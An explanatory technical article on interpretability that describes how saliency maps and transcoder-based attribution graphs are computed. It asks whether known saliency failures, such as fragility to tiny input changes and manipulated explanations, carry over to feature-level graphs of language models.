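# Do the known failures of saliency maps carry over to feature-level attribution graphs?

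## What are saliency maps and attribution graphs, and what do they have in common?

Saliency maps and attribution graphs are methods for explaining why a neural network gave a particular output for a particular input. A saliency map scores each element of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph or each word of a sentence, by how much it mattered to the output. An attribution graph, a newer method used mostly on language models, also covers the steps between input and output. It shows which internal features were active, how strongly each one contributed to the next, and how those contributions led to the output word.

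Both methods depend on gradients, which measure how fast one quantity in the network changes when another changes slightly. From 2017 onwards, researchers found that many saliency maps are unreliable in ways a viewer would not notice. It is reasonable to suspect that attribution graphs have the same faults, but whether they do depends on what each method computes.

### Saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues set out the gradient version of the saliency map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They began with an image classifier whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The weights explain that score, since a pixel with a large weight has a large effect on it. A deep network's score is nonlinear, but near any given image a weighted sum of this kind approximates it. The weights in that approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect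 to the pixels, and the saliency map displays their size. The brightest pixels are the ones where a small change would change the score the most.

A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the value of the input element. The two methods can rank inputs differently even for a very simple model. Suppose a model's output is 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, so the output is 8. The derivatives are 3 and 0.5, so a plain gradient map ranks the first input as six times as important. Gradient times input gives 3 × 1 = 3 and 0.5 × 10 = 5, which ranks the second input higher. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of an equal small change to each input, while the products measure how much of the 8 came from each.

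The products also add up to the output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, list this property as "completeness", one of several axioms researchers use to judge attribution methods because there is usually no ground truth to check against. If the model also added a constant of 1, the output would be 9 but the scores would still sum to 8. The scores would then equal only the difference between this output and the output when every input is zero.

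*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that any attribution method satisfying completeness and two further axioms, sensitivity and linearity, reduces to gradient times input on a linear model. Sensitivity includes the requirement that an input with no effect on the output scores zero. Linearity requires that when a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. On a nonlinear model, a remainder appears and reasonable methods can disagree, which is why the people who designed attribution graphs worked to make the relevant part of the model linear.

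### Sparse features, SAEs and transcoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maintains a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. In each layer, attention heads first add information from other positions to this vector. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a block of artificial neurons, then processes each position separately and adds its output. The model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

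Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, which makes them poor units for an explanation. The usual explanation for this, given in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), is that models probably represent many more concepts than they have neurons. Earlier work often used whole attention heads and MLP blocks as units instead. The resulting component-level circuits are easy to draw but coarse, because a single head or block does many jobs.

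Sparse features provide finer units. Each is a learned direction in the model's activations that is active on few inputs and often has a readable meaning. Researchers find these directions by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that reconstructs a model's activations from a few features chosen from a very large set, called the dictionary. The dictionary often contains at least 32 times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The dot product of the encoder vector and the incoming activations, usually plus a bias, is the feature's pre-activation. An activation function then sets low values to zero, and the result is the feature's activation. The feature adds its decoder vector, scaled by that activation, to the reconstruction.

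SAEs have a drawback for tracing computation through MLPs. A feature before an MLP influences a feature after it through all the neurons in between, so the derivative linking the two features changes from input to input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore used transcoders, which have the same form as SAEs but are trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Transcoder features replace the neurons, and the link between a feature in one layer and a feature in a later one becomes the dot product of the first feature's decoder vector and the second feature's encoder vector, a number that does not depend on the input.

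Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 random SAE features from the same layer of a 410-million-parameter model and judged them without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. They also studied GPT-2 small, where one transcoder feature responded most to word endings such as "owsky" and "kowski". They interpreted it as a feature for Polish surnames.

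Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder takes its input at one layer but contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Models often amplify the same information across many layers, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent the whole chain as a single feature instead of many near-copies. However, its dictionary is larger and requires more compute.

### Building the graph

The standard method for building attribution graphs comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence.

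They first replace every MLP with transcoder features. This alone is not accurate enough, because small reconstruction errors accumulate across layers. With their largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the modified model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest predictions.

To correct for these errors, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the one prompt under study, subtract the features' reconstruction of each MLP's output from the actual output, and add the difference back as a constant. Each difference becomes an error node in the graph, which feeds into other nodes but has no inputs and can't be interpreted. When the dictionary reconstructs the MLP outputs for a prompt poorly, error nodes dominate the graph. For example, in the graph for a malware request typed in scrambled letters and random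 capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

The next step is to freeze the remaining nonlinearities between features. Attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position draws from the others, depend nonlinearly on the residual stream, so Ameisen and colleagues hold them at their values from the original run. They do the same with the normalization denominators, the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to control its scale. The path from one feature to the next then involves only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The resulting graph accounts for the information that attention moved but not for why attention moved it. Some newer graphs on the website Neuronpedia also trace attention in an attempt to fill this gap.

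The result is the local replacement model. By construction, its outputs match the original model's exactly on that prompt, so even a bad dictionary would produce a match, but with larger error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They add that matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms.

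### Computing an edge

The nodes of the attribution graph are the active features at each token position, the token embeddings (the vectors with which the tokens enter the model), the error nodes and a handful of output logits. An edge runs from a source node s to a target node t, and when the source is a feature its weight is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the virtual weight: the derivative of the target's pre-activation with respect to the source's activation, with the nonlinearities frozen. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, who applied the method to a model that takes images as well as text, break the virtual weight for an ordinary (per-layer) transcoder into three factors:

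w(s→t) = (decoder vector of s)ᵀ × J × (encoder vector of t)

The source adds its decoder vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, and the target responds to the direction of its encoder vector. The matrix J describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's layer and position carries over to the target's. It is a sum over all the routes between the two. A route can stay in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or pass through attention heads, each of which multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix and a frozen attention weight. For a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight is the sum of the products of decoder vector, J and encoder vector, with one product for each layer the source contributes to before the target.

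The encoder and decoder vectors are fixed after training, but the activation a(s) and J change from prompt to prompt. J changes because it uses the attention patterns and denominators from one particular run.

In practice, one backward pass computes all of a target's incoming edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses these graphs to look for planning in the Qwen-3 models, describes the procedure. The pass starts from the target's encoder vector and computes the gradient at every earlier point in the model. Repeating this for thousands of targets takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, depending on model size. The pass stops at the MLP outputs, so each edge covers only the direct effect of one node on another. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which builds similar graphs out of neurons, compares edges with and without this stop.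 Without it, an edge also includes every indirect effect that passes through other neurons.

A small case makes the arithmetic concrete. Let the source have an activation of 2, a decoder vector of (0.6, 0.4) and a target at the same position with an encoder vector of (0.5, 0.5). Suppose that no attention route connects them and that the normalization divides by 1, so J leaves the vector unchanged. The virtual weight is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the edge weight is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. Now give the target three more inputs:

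| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge weight | Share of total (ignoring signs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature s | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Another feature | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 30% |
| Token embedding | – | – | 0.3 | 15% |
| Error node | – | – | 0.1 | 5% |

The edges add up to 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8, which is the target's pre-activation. The same holds for every feature in the graph, apart from constant terms such as biases. Implementations handle these terms differently. *DifFRACT* (2026), a version for image-generating diffusion models, collects them into one number per target and leaves them out of the edges.

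Because the sum is linear, an edge weight also equals the amount the target's pre-activation would fall if the source's activation were set to 0 and the other inputs stayed the same. Here, it would fall from 0.8 to −0.2. The target's activation does not change linearly, however, because a feature with a negative pre-activation is off. The edges are therefore exact for one step, but effects over several steps also depend on the activation functions of the features in between.

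### Pruning by influence

A raw graph is too large to read, because about a hundred features are active at each token position and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges with the least influence, which is their total direct and indirect contribution to the output logits.

To calculate influence, they drop the signs of the edge weights and rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, as in the last column of the table. A node's influence is the sum, over all paths from it to the logits, of the product of the rescaled weights along each path. Suppose the target above supplies 40% of the input to the "basketball" logit and feature s also has a direct edge worth 10%. The influence of s on that logit is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. If the graph includes several logits, each is weighted by its probability. If A is the matrix of rescaled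 weights, the sum over all paths is A + A² + A³ and so on, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The procedure then keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of all influence, and after that the edges that account for about 98% of what is left. Ameisen and colleagues picked these thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and leaves one edge in 500. Because the signs are dropped, a feature that suppresses the output counts as much as one that promotes it, so influence measures how involved a feature is but not whether it raises or lowers the logit. Still, when Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one by one on 20 prompts, influence predicted the size of the effect on the output better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the logit.

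Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, and people usually group those with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand. For the basketball prompt, this leaves two main routes, one from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general, and another from features for Michael Jordan to features related to basketball. The tidy diagrams in articles are usually these hand-grouped versions. Anthropic has released software that lets anyone produce them, and researchers from five organizations replicated and extended the method in a joint post by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues.

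### What the two methods share

An edge in an attribution graph is a gradient multiplied by an activation, both taken at a single input. This is the saliency method gradient times input, with the source feature in place of the pixel and the target's pre-activation in place of the class score. Dunefsky and colleagues write the attribution between two SAE features as input times gradient, then show how transcoders simplify it. One could therefore describe an attribution graph as thousands of small saliency maps, one for each node, joined end to end.

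The units are different, however. Pixels and tokens come with the input, whereas features come from a trained dictionary. A feature-level graph therefore depends on two sets of trained weights, the model's and the dictionary's, while a saliency map depends only on the model's. Some attribution graphs don't need a dictionary. *ADAG* (2026), a system that groups and labels the nodes automatically, starts from graphs whose units are the model's own neurons.

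The two methods also use slightly different gradients. An ordinary saliency map uses the full derivative, which includes the way a small change in the input would shift the attention patterns and the normalization. An attribution graph deliberately holds both fixed, and it stops the gradient at the MLPs and uses transcoder features in their place. This makes the function between each pair of nodes linear, and for a linear function, gradient times input is the only attribution that satisfies the usual axioms. But the graph can't be relied on to describe how the original model would respond if the attention patterns or normalization changed.

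The outputs also differ in form. A saliency map scores a fixed set of pixels, whereas an attribution graph can vary in which nodes it contains as well as in their scores. A feature can drop out of the graph because its pre-activation fell just below the activation threshold, or because its influence fell just below the pruning cut-off. Researchers therefore often compare two graphs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of nodes (or edges) the graphs share divided by the number that appear in either. Two graphs of 100 nodes that share 50 have a Jaccard index of 50/150, or one third, even though each graph shares half its nodes with the other.

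Three known failures of saliency maps are worth testing for in attribution graphs. The first is fragility, where a change to the input too small for a person to see can produce a very different map while the network's prediction stays the same. The second is failing a randomization test, which means that the map hardly changes when an experimenter replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. Such a result suggests the third failure, insensitivity to model parameters, where the map mostly reflects the picture and carries little information about what the network learned. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* mentions one symptom, that gradient times input tends to act like a filter that traces the outlines of objects, and suggests that any method that behaves like gradient times input may inherit the problem. The edges of an attribution graph are exactly gradient times input,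 computed on features instead of pixels.

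## Why can a tiny change of input alter a saliency map but not the prediction?

A saliency map shows the slope of a network's output with respect to each pixel. A function's slope can change abruptly where its value hardly changes. On the ridge of a roof, for example, a short step takes a person from an upward slope to a downward one at almost the same height. Deep networks have many such ridges, and a change too small to see can move an image across one.

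### The founding experiments

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for pairs of images that look identical to a person and get the same label from a network, but have very different saliency maps. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, labelled correctly, and let each pixel value change by no more than a fixed amount, such as 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For each photograph, they took 300 small steps in whichever direction changed the map most, and kept the version with the most altered map that still got the original label. In one example, the network labelled the image a trailer truck before and after the change, but the bright area of the map moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

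For comparison, they also randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8. On average, fewer than 300 of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000 (a Jaccard index below 0.18). This held for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the actual one and multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image.

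The overlap figure overstates the damage from random noise, which reshuffled the scores within small areas but mostly preserved the overall shape of the map. The deliberate attacks, by contrast, moved the map to other parts of the picture. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) chose what the new map would look like. They altered a photograph of a dog until its map resembled the map for a photograph of a cat. In another case, the map displayed a sentence stating that the explanation had been manipulated. Their procedure adjusts the image to reduce both the distance between its map and the target map and the change in the network's output. They ran it on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, using the classifier VGG-16. Every image kept its predicted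 label, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Three other convolutional networks gave comparable results.

Attacking a map requires knowing how it responds to small changes in the image. In these networks, the map stays exactly constant for almost all small changes and jumps at the rest. Both groups therefore designed the attack on a smoothed copy of the network and then tested the altered image on the original.

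### Kinks and curvature

The jumps in the gradient come from the activation function. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A network made of ReLUs and weighted sums is piecewise linear. The space of possible images divides into regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The gradient consists of those weights, so it is the same throughout a region. At the border between two regions, a neuron switches on or off, and the gradient jumps even though the output changes continuously.

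This can happen even in a function of one input, such as f(x) = x + 4 × ReLU(x − 1), which has a slope of 1 below x = 1 and 5 above it. When x rises from 0.999 to 1.001, the output rises by only 0.6%, from 0.999 to 1.005, but the gradient increases fivefold. Gradient times input rises from 0.999 to 5.005, which is 4 more than the output because f(x) = 5x − 4 above x = 1.

With two inputs, a small change can also flip their ranking. For example, a model that outputs the larger of two positive inputs can be written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1.001, 1.000) the output is 1.001 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the first input gets all the credit. At (1.000, 1.001) the output is still 1.001, but the gradient is (0, 1), so the second input gets all the credit. Changing each input by 0.001 has reversed the map without changing the output.

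Smooth networks have no kinks, but their slopes can still change quickly. The softplus function, (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz)), is a rounded version of the ReLU, and a larger β makes the bend tighter. Substituting it into the one-input example gives these slopes:

| Activation function | Slope at 0.999 | Slope at 1.001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Softplus, β = 1000 | 2.08 | 3.92 | 1.85 |
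| Softplus, β = 100 | 2.90 | 3.10 | 0.20 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 2.99 | 3.01 | 0.02 |

Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a general bound. All the images that give exactly the same output form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. If the surface is flat, the gradient points the same way everywhere on it. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it can swing the gradient round while the output stays fixed. For a softplus network, they prove that

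change in map ≤ β × C × distance along the surface

where the map is the gradient rescaled to length 1 and C depends on the network's weights. As β grows, the softplus approaches the ReLU and the bound stops guaranteeing anything. The distance also matters, because two images with nearly equal pixel values can be far apart along a folded surface. The bound limits how much a map can change, but a map may well change less.

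Ghorbani and colleagues argue that such small changes to each pixel are enough because an image has so many pixels. To a first approximation, a perturbation δ changes the gradient by Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the output's second derivatives. In a model that applies a smooth function g to a single weighted sum wᵀx, every component of the gradient changes by the fraction wᵀδ × g″/g′. If the perturbation moves each input by 0.001 in the direction of its weight's sign, wᵀδ is 0.001 times the sum of the sizes of the weights. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If the weights are equal in size and their squares sum to 1, their sizes add up to about 388, so wᵀδ is 0.388. For the 32 × 32 images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, it would be only 0.055, and maps for CIFAR-10 images were indeed more robust.

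In that model, all gradients change by the same fraction, so the map's shape can't change. The prediction is also as vulnerable as the map, because the same direction of input change affects both the most. In deeper networks, the direction that most affects the map differs from the one that most affects the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues showed this by calculation for a two-layer network and measured the angle between the directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that the directions can be at right angles, so an attacker can change the map without changing the prediction.

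They also pointed out that the maps in their experiments are correct. Each one accurately shows the network's sensitivity at that exact image, and this sensitivity changes from one image to the next. In the two-input model, for example, the output does depend only on whichever input is larger. But people usually read a saliency map as showing what the network relied on in the picture, and a map that holds only for images almost identical to the original is weak evidence of that.

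### A shift that the model cancels

Some saliency maps can change even without a kink or bend in the network's function. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then made a second network for the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every pixel value. They kept the weights the same but cancelled out the shift by changing the bias b of each first-layer neuron to b − wᵀm, where w is the neuron's weight vector and m is the shift. The two networks gave the same output for every picture, with an accuracy of 98.3%.

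Plain gradient maps were identical for the two networks, but gradient times input maps differed because the way the images were encoded determined which part appeared to matter. In the first network, a black background pixel has the value 0, so it scores zero whatever its gradient. In the second, a fully white pixel has the value 0, so the pen strokes score zero and the background can score highly.

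The integrated gradients maps changed when the reference image was all zeros, but not when it was set to the darkest pixel value in the data, because that value shifted along with the images. Kindermans and colleagues then used a checkerboard pattern as the shift, and the pattern appeared in the maps for both references.

This fault differs from the one Ghorbani and colleagues found. Here the change to the input is large, and the experimenter has to edit the model to cancel it. The fault comes from multiplying by the input, which makes zero the baseline even when zero has no special meaning.

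### Smoothing and its costs

Most remedies for fragile maps reduce curvature, either in the explanation or in the model. *SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced the best-known one, which adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. In the one-input example, the copies would fall on both sides of the kink, so the average slope would be near 3 whether the original point was at 0.999 or 1.001.

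Dombrowski and colleagues proposed β-smoothing, an alternative that needs one pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50. They leave the model as it is but compute the map as though its ReLUs were softplus functions with a β of around 1. For a network with one layer, they prove that this equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies and a particular bell-shaped noise distribution. For deeper networks, the maps from the two methods only look similar. Maps from both methods were much harder to manipulate than unsmoothed maps, even when the attack targeted the smoothed map directly.

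Smoothing makes the map less accurate about the model itself. In the example, the smoothed slope of 3 is stable, but the function's actual slope is always 1 or 5. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes SmoothGrad's scores as slightly less precise about the individual image than the plain gradient. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that the added noise pushes some pixels outside the range of valid values, so part of the average, by its estimate up to 12.62%, comes from inputs that could not be images. Smoothing also doesn't correct for the cancelled shift. Kindermans and colleagues found that the shift affected SmoothGrad when it was applied to gradient times input, but not when it was applied to plain gradients.

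The other approach is to train a network with less curvature. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combines softplus activations, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a penalty on the approximate size of the Hessian. Moderate weight decay improved both accuracy and robustness, but strong weight decay reduced accuracy. Computing the Hessian's size exactly for every training example is possible, though *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) calls it very time-consuming.

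*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) argues that such penalties flatten the function only at the training examples. It instead limits the curvature of the whole network through the slopes and curvatures of the individual layers, and reports more robust gradients with no loss of training accuracy. Retraining this way produces a different model, so it can't make an existing model's maps more reliable.

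### Fragile explanation or fragile model?

If a network behaves differently on two similar images, a good explanation ought to differ too. An early measure of stability ignored this and divided the change in the explanation by the change in the input. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* where this measure is misleading. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points and then moved some points slightly. The network's predictions stayed the same, but its internal activations for some of the moved points now resembled those for the other class. An explanation that stayed the same would have hidden this change in how the network reached its predictions.

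They therefore proposed three ratios. In each, the numerator is the proportional change in the explanation. The denominators are:

- for relative input stability, the proportional change in the input
- for relative representation stability, the proportional change in the model's internal activations
- for relative output stability, the change in the logits.

Each measure takes the largest ratio over nearby inputs with the same predicted class and sets a minimum for the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Despite the measures' names, a higher value means a less stable explanation.

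Suppose a 1% change in an image changes its saliency map by 50%. Relative input stability is 50, which suggests the map is unstable. If the model's activations changed by 40%, relative representation stability is only 50/40 = 1.25, and the map was mostly following a change inside the model. If the activations changed by 1%, the ratio is 50, and the change in activations doesn't explain the change in the map. Relative output stability can't distinguish these cases for the attacks described above, because every successful attack keeps the output nearly fixed and so produces a large ratio.

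Even relative representation stability does not test whether a map is correct. Near a kink, activations change continuously while the gradient jumps, so the ratio of map change to activation change can be large even when the gradient is correct on both sides. The measures are also sensitive to scores near zero, where a trivial change is proportionally large.

Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a random control on three tabular datasets covering credit, bail and income, with 100 test cases per dataset and 50 small perturbations of each case. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output measures, by 12.7% on average. These models were small and had few inputs, and the earlier attack experiments on image classifiers measured changes in maps and predictions without comparing activations, so it remains unclear how much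 of the fragility in those experiments reflects a change in the network's own processing.

### Current vision models

The early experiments used convolutional networks, but many current vision models are transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Transformers typically use smooth activation functions, so curvature matters more than kinks, and attention adds further nonlinearity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) still lists adversarial manipulation among the common failures of attribution methods.

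Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, compared a transformer, ViT-B16, with a convolutional network, ResNet-18. For each photograph, they found the class that the model ranked second, took an image of that class and faintly blended its highest-scoring pixels into the photograph. This takes one step and requires only the model's predictions and explanations, not its weights. For plain gradients and two other methods, the blending changed the maps more than random noise of the same strength did. The effect was larger on ViT-B16 than on ResNet-18. The strongest blends were visible, so not every setting they tried counts as an imperceptible attack.

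*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, testing 13 methods on eight vision models. Methods that did well on convolutional networks often did badly on transformers. Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, which use gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer, had limited robustness on transformers where every patch can attend to every other. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers and uses no gradients, gave consistently stable maps but was poor at locating the object. Stability alone therefore doesn't make a method good, since a method that gave the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

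New methods try to address the same weakness. *DAVE* (2026) describes gradient maps for vision transformers as prone to unstable pixel scores and artifacts of the architecture, and tries to isolate the part of the gradient that stays stable. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains transformers so that the map for a mirrored image matches the mirrored map of the original image. On ViT-B/16, a stability score of 0.14 nearly doubled to 0.27, and the larger ViT-L/16 improved from 0.15 to 0.23, though accuracy fell slightly on both. Mirroring changes an image much more than the attacks do, so the low starting scores show an inconsistency that goes beyond sensitivity to tiny perturbations.

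Saliency maps computed without gradients can have the same problem. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Their heatmaps show how similar each image patch is to a written label, and computing them requires no gradient. On ImageNet, the Jaccard index between the top-scoring patches before and after the attack was between 0.45 and 0.55, while no predicted probability changed by more than 0.004. The maps changed less on Flickr30k, another set of photographs, where the index was between 0.73 and 0.87.

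CLIP's prediction depends on a summary vector for the whole image, so an attacker can alter the vectors for individual patches without changing the prediction, as long as the summary still matches the same label best. But the summary sometimes changed too. For the ViT-B/16 version on ImageNet, the cosine similarity between the summaries before and after the attack was 0.805, where 1 would mean no change in direction. By Agarwal and colleagues' reasoning, some of the change in those heatmaps may reflect a real change in how the model represented the image.

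## Can a small change of input alter an attribution graph in the same way?

A saliency map can jump when a neuron between the pixels and the output switches on or off. The edges of an attribution graph avoid these jumps because transcoder features replace the MLP neurons. But features have their own thresholds, and a feature that falls below its threshold disappears from the graph. One can derive how much this matters from the edge formula, but the result is not an experimental finding.

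### What the edge formula implies

An edge weight is the source feature's activation times the virtual weight, and the virtual weight varies between prompts only through the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. If a change of input leaves the attention patterns, the denominators and the set of active features unchanged, the virtual weights stay constant and each edge weight changes in proportion to its source's activation. For example, with a virtual weight of 0.5, a 1% rise in the source's activation, from 2 to 2.02, raises the edge weight by 1%, from 1.00 to 1.01. In the earlier one-input example, by contrast, a 0.2% change in the input near the kink multiplied the gradient by five.

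Neurons inside the MLPs still switch on and off as the input changes. This affects the graph only through the MLP's output, which changes continuously. Any part of that change the features don't reproduce goes into the error node, whose edges also change continuously.

### When a feature crosses its threshold

The jumps come from the features' activation function. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which returns zero when the pre-activation is below a threshold and otherwise returns the pre-activation. A feature with a threshold of 1.0 therefore has an activation of either zero or at least 1.0.

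Suppose such a feature has a pre-activation of 1.02, and the MLP's actual output along the feature's decoder direction is 1.00. The feature contributes 1.02, so the error is −0.02. A small change of input lowers the pre-activation to 0.98 and the MLP output to 0.97. The feature is now off and contributes nothing, so the error becomes 0.97. The table shows the contributions of the feature and the error to a later feature, assuming a virtual weight of 0.5 and no other features writing in this direction.

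| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Feature's activation | 1.02 | 0 |
| MLP output in this direction | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Error | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| Edge from the feature | 0.51 | none |
| Edge from the error node | −0.01 | 0.485 |
| Total input to the later feature | 0.50 | 0.485 |

The later feature's input and the model's output barely change. But the earlier feature's share of that input, measured in absolute values, drops from 98% to zero, and an error node that nobody can interpret replaces it. This resembles the saliency failure, in which the value changes smoothly while the explanation changes abruptly.

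The effect also spreads backwards through the graph. Error nodes have no inputs, so a path that ran from a word in the prompt through this feature now stops at the error node. The word and any features between it and the lost feature lose the influence they had through this path, and pruning may then remove them too. Losing the feature doesn't switch off later features, because the local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations exactly, so later features get the same total input whether it comes from a feature or from an error node.

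A feature at its threshold is also at its weakest active level. A feature with a threshold of 1.0 and an activation of 10 would have to lose 90% of its activation before it disappeared. Small changes should therefore remove weakly active features and leave the strongest ones in place. Ameisen and colleagues note that small activations often have several unrelated meanings, so some of the lost features would have been hard to interpret anyway.

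The size of the jump depends on the type of dictionary. With an ordinary ReLU, a feature's activation falls smoothly to zero, so its outgoing edges fade out without a jump. A TopK dictionary keeps a fixed number of the most active features, so a feature can drop out because another became more active, even if its own pre-activation stayed the same.

Pruning adds a second cut-off. For a prompt that asked for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues built graphs with several pruning thresholds. Keeping 80% of the influence left 55 nodes, while keeping 90% left 137. The 82 extra nodes together carry only about a tenth of the influence, so many of them must have similarly low scores. A slight change in influence could reorder such nodes and move some across the cut-off. Two displayed graphs can therefore look more different than the unpruned graphs they come from.

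### How small changes can add up

A small change of input may move many features across their thresholds, depending on how the change spreads through the model. A feature's pre-activation is often a small difference between large numbers. For example, inputs of +5.00 and −3.98 sum to 1.02, just above a threshold of 1.0. If the positive input falls by 1%, the sum is 0.97 and the feature switches off.

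Many tiny changes can also add up. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This interference is usually too weak to matter, but an attacker can choose changes that all push a target feature the same way. Suppose 40 features each change by 0.02, and each has an overlap of 0.05 with the target. Together they shift the target by 40 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.04, enough to raise it from 0.98 to 1.02.

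Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 units. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training models to resist attacks reduced the superposition. In ResNet-18, they could test only the second effect and had to estimate superposition from how well an SAE reconstructed the activations. Neither experiment involved a language model or measured whether an explanation changed, so they are evidence for the mechanism but not for how often it would alter a graph.

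Attention can also magnify small changes. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, which is smooth but can be steep. With scores of 20 and 19, two tokens receive 73% and 27% of the attention. Changing each score by about 5%, to 19 and 20, swaps the percentages, and an edge that runs through this head from the first token shrinks by almost two thirds. Because softmax has no threshold, this effect is closer to the curvature that makes smooth networks' saliency maps unstable.

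Such a swap can leave the output unchanged. If a prompt contains the name "Sally" twice and the head copies the name, it can move its attention from one mention to the other and still produce "Sally". The graph would then trace the answer to the other mention, and the graph would be correct in both cases.

### What counts as a small change of text

The attacks on image classifiers changed each pixel slightly. Text has no equivalent, because a token can only be replaced with a different token. A researcher could add a little noise to the vectors that represent the tokens, but the result would usually not correspond to any text. For text, "small" can refer to the number of edits, the difference in meaning or the change in output, and a change that is small by one of these measures is often large by another.

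Edit distance counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It is easy to measure but doesn't track changes in meaning. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning with a single edit, and a paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing nearly every word.

Whether two inputs mean the same thing is closer to what matters, but that usually takes judgement. Chemistry is an exception, because chemists can write the same molecule as several strings of characters, depending on which atom they start from. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) used such strings to test SAE features in a model of molecules, and reported that the overlap between active features depended on the layer. Some early features seemed to track chemical content whatever the order of the atoms, while many deeper ones followed the order in which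 the model processed the string. Even when two inputs mean the same thing, a model may process them differently, and its features should then differ too.

An unchanged output is the weakest of the three criteria, since a model can reach the same answer in many ways. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Comparing any two would show different features behind the same output, but that wouldn't make the explanation fragile, because the sentences were different.

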